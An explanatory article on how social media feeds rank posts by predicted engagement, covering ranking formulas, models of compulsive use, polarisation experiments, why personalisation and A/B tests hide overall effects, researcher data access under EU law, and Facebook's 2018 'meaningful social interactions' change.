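# Engagement-optimising feeds: their effects on society and why personalisation hid them

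## How a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, X or TikTok. The feed is produced by a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger pool. Most of these systems use a fairly simple method, ordering posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Because people behave differently, the predictions differ too, so each user gets a personalised feed, whose contents and order the platform computes separately for them. Critics blame this ranking method for political hostility, the spread of falsehoods and harm to teenagers. The platforms dispute much of that, and the evidence is uneven.

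### From newest-first to machine learning

The older design is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Twitter (now X) kept close to it until 2016. A chronological feed can contain far more posts than users will see, so somebody has to decide which ones they miss. In his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that Instagram reported its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, before it began ranking them.

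Facebook took up that job early. It launched its News Feed in September 2006, and at first its staff adjusted the order by hand. Chris Cox, later the company's vice-president of product, described the work as "turning knobs": photos up a little, stories from apps down a little, often in response to angry emails. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* (2013) traces what came next. Facebook moved to a formula called EdgeRank, which gave every item a priority from three ingredients:

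priority = affinity × weight × time decay

Engineers wrote the rules for affinity, weight and time decay themselves. Affinity measured how close the user was to the poster, and rose if the two had recently interacted. Weight depended on the type of item or action, with photos counting for more than plain text. Time decay lowered an item's priority as it aged. The feed therefore ran roughly newest-first, but yesterday's photo from a close friend could appear above a new text post from an acquaintance.

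By about 2011 Facebook had dropped EdgeRank for machine learning, in which software finds patterns in records of past behaviour. Lars Backstrom, who managed News Feed ranking, estimated in 2013 that the model contained as many as 100,000 weights. The training process set each weight, rather than an engineer. Under EdgeRank, somebody at Facebook had to decide that photos were more interesting than text. Narayanan points out that a trained model can learn each user's preferences, and may favour photos for one person and events for another.

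### From candidate posts to a screen

Facebook engineers Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) explain the newer system step by step in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, using an imaginary user called Juan. Since Juan's last visit, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, and a page he follows has posted an article about viewing the Milky Way.

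The system first gathers more than a thousand candidate posts for Juan. These are the posts his friends, groups and pages have made since he last logged in, older posts he never reached, and posts he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500, because the more powerful models are too slow to run on all of them.

Next, the models estimate the probability that Juan will like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each remaining post. According to Narayanan, these estimates are essentially based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The models rely mostly on users' past behaviour. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Age, gender and location matter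 mostly for new users, who don't have such a record yet.

The predictions can disagree. Juan may be more likely to like Saanvi's video than the Milky Way article, and more likely to comment on the article than on the video. The system needs one number to sort by, so it combines the predictions into a ranking score, usually a weighted sum:

ranking score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

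Here P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives a like. Facebook published a formula of this form in 2021, which Social Media Today reprinted, and X (2026) gives the same sum in the documentation for its "For You" feed. X lists 15 predicted actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which have negative weights and so lower a post's rank.

The last steps before display are filtering and arrangement. Facebook checks posts for rule-breaking content before the main scoring, and afterwards applies variety rules so that a user does not get one video after another. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's analysis of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that the second such post keeps 62.5% of its original score and the third keeps 43.75%. The same code narrows a few thousand candidate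 posts to 50 and displays 35 of them.

Then the user scrolls, and everything the user does or fails to do becomes data for the next round of predictions.

### A worked example

For example, either of two posts could go at the top of one person's feed. The models predict a 10% chance that this person will like post A, a 1% chance that they will comment on it and a 0.5% chance that they will share it. They predict that post B is less likely to get a like, but more likely to get a comment or a share.

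| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score, all weights 1 | Score, weights 1, 15 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.275 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.890 |

With equal weights, A scores slightly higher than B. If the platform counts a comment as 15 likes and a share as 5, B scores more than three times as high as A, even though the posts and the person are the same. A small change in the weights is enough to reverse the order, since B overtakes A once the weight on comments exceeds 1.125, with likes and shares left at 1.

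Post B might be a friend asking for advice about a sick parent, or it might be a taunt about immigrants. Both draw comments, and the formula has no term for anger, accuracy or quality that would distinguish them, so it counts a furious comment the same as a kind one. In addition to this formula, a platform can train a separate model to detect content such as hate speech, and demote what it finds.

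The weights, unlike the 100,000 numbers inside a prediction model, are a business decision. People at the company choose them, and can change them in an afternoon. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply that drew an answer from the post's author counted for 75 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X published a working set of weights on 13 August 2026, and by then copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. (Facebook's weights after its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" became the most argued-over of all.)

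X gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions have low predicted probabilities, so they need large weights to noticeably affect a post's score. For example, if the model gives a viewer a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post's score in that viewer's feed falls by 0.234.

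Even a full list of weights doesn't fully explain a feed's ranking. When X released an earlier version of its code in January 2026, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at a German media research institute, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the feed's biases are now in the trained model rather than in code that anyone can read. If insults reliably draw replies, the model will predict replies to insults, and the feed can favour them without a programmer writing a rule to do so. Wiedemann was giving an expert opinion, not reporting a measurement, but the mechanism follows directly from the formula.

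### Engagement as a proxy

Platforms want advertising revenue and users who come back. These goals are little help to software that has to choose, within a second, which of 500 posts to show first, because nobody can trace next year's revenue to the position of one post. Engagement, such as comments, can be measured immediately and for every post, so platforms optimise it as a proxy for those goals. An engaged user sees more advertisements today and is more likely to return tomorrow.

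A second assumption, which economists call revealed preference, is that what people choose shows what they want. If that holds, a feed that maximises engagement also serves its users, so the proxy looks benign as well as profitable.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when engagement doesn't reflect what users want. It assumes a platform that wants only to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour. The paper compares this platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been the right choice if it had held salad.

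In their model each user has two selves. An impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. A considered self, "system 2", decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe the content and the user's alternatives:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
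- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. During the first, the user is getting something out of the feed, and this lasts 1/(1−*q*) items on average. After that the considered self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This tail lasts *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, gives the user nothing, and costs *W* for each item. Adding the parts together:

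expected engagement = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

expected benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

Moreishness raises the number of items a user views and lowers the user's benefit. As an illustration, with *v* at 1.5, *W* at 1, *q* at 0.9 and no moreishness (*p* at zero), the user views 10 items and gains 5 units of benefit. If *p* rises to 0.8, the user views 14 items but gains only 1 unit. If the platform instead improves its content, keeping *p* at zero and raising *q* to about 0.93, the user also views 14 items but gains 7 units. The platform records 14 items in both cases, so it can be badly misled about how much users benefit.

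If *p* rises further, to five-sixths, engagement peaks at 15 items and the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the considered self stops opening the app, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. They offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users quit "cold turkey" after months of apparently rising enthusiasm.

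This theoretical argument shows that even a benevolent platform could go wrong in this way, but not how much of any real feed is "chips", content that people keep consuming without liking it. Some evidence that real feeds contain such content comes from a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. He described company research which found that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Naomi Shiffman, a fellow of the Integrity Institute, a group of current and former platform staff, builds on that note in a set of slides, *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*. Shiffman reasons that if harmful posts draw more engagement, a system that sorts by predicted engagement will move them towards the top.

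There is also a serious case for ranking by predicted engagement, because clicks and comments, though noisy, carry a lot of information about what people value. People comment on their friends' news, for example, because they care about their friends. In one case of the same model by Kleinberg and colleagues, better content raises both engagement and benefit. In another, moreish content is also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. Narayanan, who is critical of engagement optimisation, gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey, where he lives. The town is too small to support a dedicated food account, but TikTok can infer from his behaviour that he likes both Princeton and food, and occasionally show him a video about a local restaurant from an account he would never follow.

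Platforms can ask people directly what they value, but they get far fewer answers than records of behaviour. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on completed views, rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey responses, because viewing records were orders of magnitude more plentiful. Lada and colleagues describe how Facebook asks people whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to decide how much each predicted action should count. Such surveys provide some check on engagement as a proxy, and platforms have also tested other ranking goals. But even with well-chosen weights, the predictions still come from behaviour, which reflects both people's impulses and their considered preferences.

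### Two feedback loops

So far the user's tastes and the supply of posts have stood still. In practice both respond to the ranking.

In the first loop, the user's clicks feed back into the ranking. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a high-ranked post gets clicks partly because of its position. The system then records those clicks as signs of interest. Engineers try to correct for position but do so imperfectly, and a person who lingers on one quarrel will probably see another. Shiffman argues that each round shows the user a slightly more extreme version of what they engaged with before. That is a stronger claim than saying the feed shows more of the same, and researchers have disputed it for years, particularly for YouTube.

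The second loop involves the people who make the posts. Narayanan estimates that if one post is 10% more engaging than another, the system can compound the difference until the first has a hundred times the reach, so creators study what draws engagement. A former social media producer at Fox News said that the channel deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments. American politicians became less civil on Twitter as incivility won them attention. Advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus spread because hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so even one click per thousand viewers counts as success, and viewers who close the page in disgust are not counted.

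This second loop changes the pool of candidate posts. Even a user who has never responded to provocative posts will have more of them in the pool, because other users' responses made them worth producing.

### Testing the loop with real people

These loops are hard to observe on a live platform because tastes, posts and ranking all change at once. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with paid American participants on a small news site that the researchers built and whose ranking they controlled.

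The first, in May and June 2025, measured how people behave when news items are not ranked. Each of the 432 participants saw four sets of ten items, in random order. Each set covered a single event on one of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. It included two items from outlets at each of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. Participants had to click on one item in each set, and could then say whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing.

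Moving an item up one place made it about 9% more likely to be clicked. People also favoured items that matched their own position, choosing them at roughly one and a half times the chance rate if they were at the extremes and twice the chance rate if they were in the centre. About half of the people at the extremes would have liked or shared what they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists.

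In the second experiment, the ranking changed in response to participants' behaviour. The researchers divided 1,534 new participants between two systems. In the neutral one, every click added one point to an item's popularity, and everybody saw the same list. In the other, a like or share added 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants each had a separate list that only their own group's behaviour could change. The researchers ran each system three times on each topic from a random start, producing 24 evolving lists, with about 253 people using each.

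Under the second system, clicks on extreme items from a participant's own side rose by about 20% on both the left and the right. Clicks on centrist news fell by 15 to 20%, and clicks on items matching a user's own position, whatever their strength, rose by 13% across all users. This happened because a minority of participants reacted often, which moved the items they liked up the list, where others on their side clicked on them. On the neutral system, centrist items had an average place of 2.4 out of ten and extreme-right items 7.7. On the right-wing participants' list, extreme-right items rose to 3.2 and centrist ones fell to 5.5. Centrist participants, who also had their own list, showed no significant change.

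Consumption became more extreme on every topic, though not significantly so for climate change, and left and right moved further apart on every topic except gender policies. The experiment had only three lists per topic and system, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation, but the effects hold up when the researchers group clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on in an artificial setting that required them to click, and did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

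The comparison also changed two things at once, adding a bonus for likes and shares and splitting the audience into separate lists, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the shift. The researchers used simulations to separate the effects, based on the habits they had measured in the first experiment. Each change alone made simulated reading more extreme and more divided, and splitting the audience widened the gap between left and right more than the bonus did.

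## Why a personalised feed hides its overall effect

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran the site used in their experiment and kept every news list, so they could compare the lists, while each participant saw only one. On a commercial platform, the company holds all the feeds, while users, journalists and regulators see them one at a time. Even with all the feeds, the companies did not see some of the effects.

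### No front page to inspect

Each user of a personalised feed sees different posts, so nobody can judge its overall effect from their own feed. A newspaper prints one front page, so anyone who thinks it inflammatory can buy a copy and point to the headline. Similarly, a regulator can record a broadcast. People may disagree about what they see, but they are arguing about the same material. On Facebook, a politician who hears that the site is spreading hatred can open the app and find a nephew's graduation photos, even if other users are seeing hateful posts.

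In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the American activist Eli Pariser used the title phrase for the personal selection of information that software builds around each user. He had noticed that his conservative friends were vanishing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. He also asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill, and one got investment information while the other got news of the spill. Pariser argued that people are alone in their bubbles, cannot see them and never chose to enter them, whereas someone who turns on a partisan cable channel knows its slant and shares the channel with other viewers.

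The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave another early warning in August 2014, when protests broke out in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown. Her Twitter feed, then still chronological, filled with posts about the protests that night. Her Facebook feed showed almost nothing about them until the next morning, when posts that friends had written hours earlier appeared. Tufekci could see the effect of the ranking because she could compare her Facebook feed with an unranked one covering the same event.

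The danger of personalised feeds was public knowledge years before the scandals of the later 2010s. But Pariser and Tufekci had each seen only a few feeds, so neither could tell how many other people's feeds had changed in the same way, or by how much.

### Users who did not know about the ranking

Many people had no reason to make Tufekci's comparison, because they did not know that Facebook left anything out. Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014) cited an informal survey of Facebook users which found that almost none of them knew about the filtering. Some of the same researchers then interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015). They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their feed.

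Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) believed that their Facebook feed showed every story from their friends and the pages they followed. Social Science Space, reporting on the project, described this group as "not aware or uncertain" and said the interviews ran from April to November 2013. The researchers recruited participants to match the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, but they did not draw a random sample. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so 62.5% is a poor estimate for the country. The result is still good evidence that daily users could miss the ranking entirely, since all but one of the participants used Facebook at least once a day.

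The 15 people who did know had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more than others, and seven had reasoned that with so many posts Facebook must be filtering somehow. The 15 opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were among the 15, because Facebook showed page managers how many people each post had reached. Awareness did not noticeably depend on how long people had been members, how many friends they had or how much of their friends' material Facebook was hiding. Eslami and colleagues concluded that simply looking at a ranked feed doesn't reveal that it is ranked.

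In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. A Norwegian survey by Anne-Britt Gran and colleagues, published in 2021, found that 61% of people reported little or no awareness of algorithms in general. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a trend, but awareness has probably grown since, now that several apps put a "Following" tab beside a "For You" tab. However, users who know that a feed is ranked still can't see what it shows other people.

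### Mistaking the ranking for friends, or for oneself

People who don't know that their feed is ranked find other explanations for what they see. When participants in the Illinois study missed a friend's story, some thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely, and others drew conclusions about the friend.

Eslami and colleagues built a tool called FeedVis, which showed every story a participant's friends had posted over up to a week beside only the stories Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of the participants who had not known that Facebook ranked stories found that they had been wrong about friends whose stories never appeared. Seven had assumed that those friends didn't post. One believed that a friend with family troubles had deactivated her account. Another had never seen a certain friend post anything, and said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that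 person".

Participants also cared more about people than about posts. When allowed to rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends between "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, but switched only 17% of a sample of posts between shown and hidden. More than half came to appreciate the filtering once they saw how much trivia it removed. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. This is evidence that the ranking serves individual users well, but it also means that user complaints are a weak warning of wider harm, because someone can be content with a feed that is part of a pattern harmful to others.

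The feed's effect is harder to see with political content, because the feed learns from users' clicks and so comes to reflect their preferences. In 2015, Facebook's researchers published a study in *Science* of 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. According to a critical commentary on The Society Pages, a sociology site, the ranking showed liberals 8% less conservative news and conservatives 5% less liberal news than an unranked feed would have. Users' clicks then reduced this exposure by a further 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. Facebook's researchers concluded that individual choice mattered more than ranking.

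On those numbers, that was true of conservatives but not of liberals. The study also counted some responses to ranking as choice, because clicks depend partly on a post's position. Still, single-digit reductions are much smaller than Pariser's metaphor of a sealed bubble suggests. The users in the study were also unusual because they declared their politics, and nobody outside Facebook could repeat the analysis on users who didn't.

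### What an average leaves out

Even a platform with complete records would naturally measure its users' exposure to harmful material as an average. That average can look reassuring even when a small group of users sees a great deal of such material.

For example, suppose that harmful posts make up 30% of the feed for 1% of users, and 0.1% of the feed for everyone else. The average is

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.399%

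or about four posts in every thousand. A platform where every user's feed was 0.4% harmful would report the same number. In the first case, though, an unlucky user sees 300 harmful posts in every thousand, and 1% of the users receive three-quarters of all the harmful views. If the platform has 100 million users, that is a million people.

An outside researcher is in a worse position to detect the effect. If she recruits 100 users at random and the affected group is 1% of users, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that she recruits nobody from the group, finds a rate of 0.1% and sees no sign of trouble. There is another 37% chance that she recruits exactly one affected person, who will look like an outlier or a mistake. She needs 299 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 3,000 to expect 30, which is roughly enough to start drawing conclusions about the group. The people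 in most trouble may also be the least likely to volunteer, which would make the group even harder to detect.

Real exposure can be at least this uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and worked out what each person could have seen from the accounts they followed during the 2016 election. One per cent of the people accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. In late 2020, Facebook announced that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content. That average may have been accurate, but nobody could tell from it whether the views were spread thinly across many users or fell mostly on a few. Facebook could have used its own records to publish the rate for the worst-affected 1% as well.

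### What a company's own experiments miss

Besides looking at averages, platforms test most changes with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed product and compare them with the rest. These tests are excellent for measuring how a change affects the people who get it, but they work badly when there are spillovers, or effects on other people. A feed has many spillovers because users read each other's posts.

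Suppose that 5% of the posts on a platform are angry, and that each angry post is as likely to appear in a feed as a calm one. The company tests a new ranking on 1% of users, making angry posts twice as likely to appear. The angry share of those users' feeds rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

If a creator's posts get 20,000 views each, about 200 of those views come from users in the test. If the creator's angry posts get twice as many views from that group, their total rises to about 20,200 each. That 1% gain is too small to notice because views already vary so much from post to post. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2022 paper which found that a TikTok account's most popular video gets, on average, 64 times the views of its median one. Creators therefore don't change what they post, and the test measures the new ranking only with the kinds of posts they were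 already making.

After a full launch, the same angry post gets nearly 40,000 views, and creators notice. If they respond by doubling the share of angry posts from 5% to 10%, those posts make up about 18% of what people see under the new ranking. The actual rise is then about 13 percentage points, compared with the 4.5 measured in the test.

| | Angry share of posts written | Angry share of posts seen |
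|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5% | 5% |
| Test group, 1% of users | 5% | 9.5% |
| Everyone, after creators adapt | 10% | 18% |
| Users kept on the old ranking | 10% | 10% |

A holdout, a randomly chosen group kept off a change for a long period, helps only partly. Its members have the old ranking, but they read posts from creators who have adapted to the new one. Comparing the two groups after launch gives a gap of 8 points, still well short of 13. (Some reformers want the law to require holdouts, mainly because they do catch slow effects on individual users.)

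These figures are invented, and the size of the real effect would depend on how strongly creators respond. Spillovers also arise when users share posts. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network in this way. Making users 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely reduced it tenfold. A company that tested the 20% cut on only 1% of users would hardly affect the post's spread, and could reasonably conclude that the cut did little.

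Short tests also miss effects that take time to appear. Facebook learned that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year only because it ran an unusually long test. Most tests are far shorter. Narayanan adds that some harms would escape a test of any length. If a ranking damages an election, it affects users in both the test and control groups, as well as people who have never opened the app, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the damage.

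A company could therefore honestly report that its tests had found no harm. This doesn't mean companies knew nothing, since the documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that employees worried a good deal about ranking.

### Measuring from outside

Outside researchers have depended on the data companies let them collect. In 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms. For most of the 2010s the main alternative to such studies was an API, which lets a researcher's program request data from a platform's servers.

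The best-known tool of this sort for Facebook was CrowdTangle, which the company bought in 2016. It listed public posts by pages and groups, with their likes, comments and shares. In 2020 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose used it to publish a daily list of the ten American link posts with the most engagement, and posts by right-wing commentators often made up most of the list. Facebook correctly objected that engagement is not the same as reach, but CrowdTangle did not supply reach, and Facebook held the reach figures that would have settled the dispute. CrowdTangle also could not show which users had seen a post or where it had appeared in their feeds.

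Even this limited view has shrunk. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in 2024. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that X now charges heavily for its API and that TikTok's research API is incomplete and full of bugs.

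Other researchers bypassed the companies and collected feeds from users. The Markup, an American news organisation, launched Citizen Browser in 2020. It paid a national panel of people to install software that copied what Facebook showed them and removed personal details. In January 2021 it reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to its panel, although the company had said before the election that it had stopped. No single user could have established this from their own feed, because one stray recommendation proves little.

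The Ad Observatory at New York University worked in a similar way. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements left out much of this targeting information. In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle. It said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. The FTC publicly told Facebook that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

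Researchers now mostly use one of three methods to study what feeds show. In a sock-puppet audit, they run artificial accounts and record what the feed recommends to each one. In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what they were shown, usually a file that the platform must provide to users on request. The third method uses a browser extension to copy the feed as it loads.

| Method | What it shows well | Where it falls short |
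|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | Whether the system treats two accounts differently when only one thing about them differs, such as age or what they watch | Artificial accounts don't behave like people, and the results give no idea how many real users have feeds like theirs |
| Data donation | What real people watched or clicked on over months, including on phones | The files often omit posts that the user scrolled past, and donors choose themselves |
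| Browser extension | The posts on a real user's screen, in order, with the advertisements | It usually misses phone apps, volunteers choose themselves, and a change to the site's code can break it |

An audit can therefore show that a feed will fill up with extreme dieting videos for an account that lingers on them, but not how many teenagers have such a feed. Donations and extensions can begin to count real people, but the panel problem above still applies, so if 1% of users were badly affected, a panel of 2,000 would include about 20 of them. None of the three methods shows what the same person would have seen under a different ranking. FeedVis came close to showing this in 2013, but it needed access to the posts of participants' friends, and Facebook stopped giving apps that kind of access in 2015.

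### The privacy argument

Facebook had a good reason to close off this access. An academic had used the same kind of access, through a quiz app, to collect data on as many as 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took the quiz, and had passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Companies have cited the danger ever since. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, TikTok argued in 2025 that easing its safeguards for researchers could bring the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's platform law, into conflict with the GDPR, its data protection law. TikTok asked regulators to clarify how to reconcile the two. The European Data Protection Board has since adopted general guidance on how the laws interact, in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

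Privacy is a strong reason to withhold private messages, and records that could identify a person's friends, from researchers. It is a weak reason to withhold political advertisements, and it hardly applies to a table showing how exposure to harmful posts varies across millions of unnamed users. The usual reply to the privacy argument is that platforms apply it selectively. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) describes a September 2026 lecture in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, pointed out that companies which call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell it to paying customers. This is more a charge of inconsistency than an answer, because selling data doesn't make it safe to share.

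### Access under European law

The EU has tried to stop companies from deciding for themselves whether researchers can see their data. Its Digital Services Act makes very large platforms, those that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these platforms' data.

The first covers public data, such as posts anyone can view, and researchers apply directly to the platform. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the University of Amsterdam's repository, lists early obstacles, including inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data. Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters.

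The European Commission has begun to enforce researchers' access to platform data. In October 2025 it announced its preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). Meta told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that it disagreed. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbid researchers to collect public data independently, for instance by scraping (copying pages automatically). This was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

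The second route, which opened in late October 2025, covers data that only the company holds. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be free of commercial interests, study a "systemic risk" to the EU or the measures against it, publish their results free of charge, and show that they can keep the data secure. A regulator in the researchers' own country can give an opinion, but the regulator where the platform has its European base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves the application, it can send the platform a "reasoned request". *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes this request as requiring the company to provide the data.

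Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened, requesting TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven criteria. Both work full time at universities, but they failed to prove they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They blame themselves for much of this because they treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They also defend the high burden of proof because the data are so sensitive.

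Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No one had obtained any data by then, and in mid-September Weller reported that regulators had still not approved any applications. Britain is further behind. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a similar scheme, but a taskforce reported in September 2026 that researchers still face "significant barriers" (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

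Researchers have asked, among other requests under the European rules, for records of the platforms' own A/B tests. Those would at least show what the companies measured before each change to the ranking. For now, outsiders learn about such tests mainly through leaks and lawsuits, or when a company agrees to take part in a study, as Meta did with a group of academics for the 2020 American election.

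## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which it said would bring friends and families closer together. Within two years its own researchers had evidence that the new ranking also rewarded angry and divisive posts. Most of that evidence stayed inside the company until a leak in September 2021, which is also the only reason the change is known in detail.

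### Why Facebook changed its goal

Facebook said it made the change for its users' well-being. In *Hard Questions*, published a month earlier, two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), reviewed the studies on social media and mood and concluded that the effect depends on how people use it. People who read a lot without interacting tended to feel worse, while those who exchanged messages and comments, especially with close friends, reported less loneliness and depression. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned University of Michigan students either to read Facebook for ten minutes or to post and talk to friends there, and the readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day.

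This argument supported more conversation with friends, but not more interaction of every kind. The same review cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as the average person reported worse mental health than average. None of the research it described showed a benefit from arguing with strangers under a news story.

Facebook also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. In their *Wall Street Journal* article on the leaked documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Employees feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. They suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts by friends, though a data scientist admitted in 2020 that the teams "never really figured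 out why metrics declined".

Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses. His examples included a friend seeking advice and "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion". Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to get more out of it.

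### Points for each interaction

Mosseri did not say how much each interaction would count. Hagey and Horwitz found the weights in the leaked documents, which described a points system that Facebook used to measure the change's success.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

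Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute pieces together how the points entered the ranking. It was the usual weighted sum of predicted engagements, with an extra term for how close the user was to the poster:

MSI score = closeness × [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …]

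With these weights, a 1% chance of a significant comment adds as much to a post's score as a 30% chance of a like.

The closeness term is a little odd, because a trained model should learn which users prefer their friends to brands. Narayanan reads it as a deliberate attempt to favour friends even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement. So the formula did favour friends, as Facebook had promised, but it also heavily rewarded comments, whether or not they were friendly.

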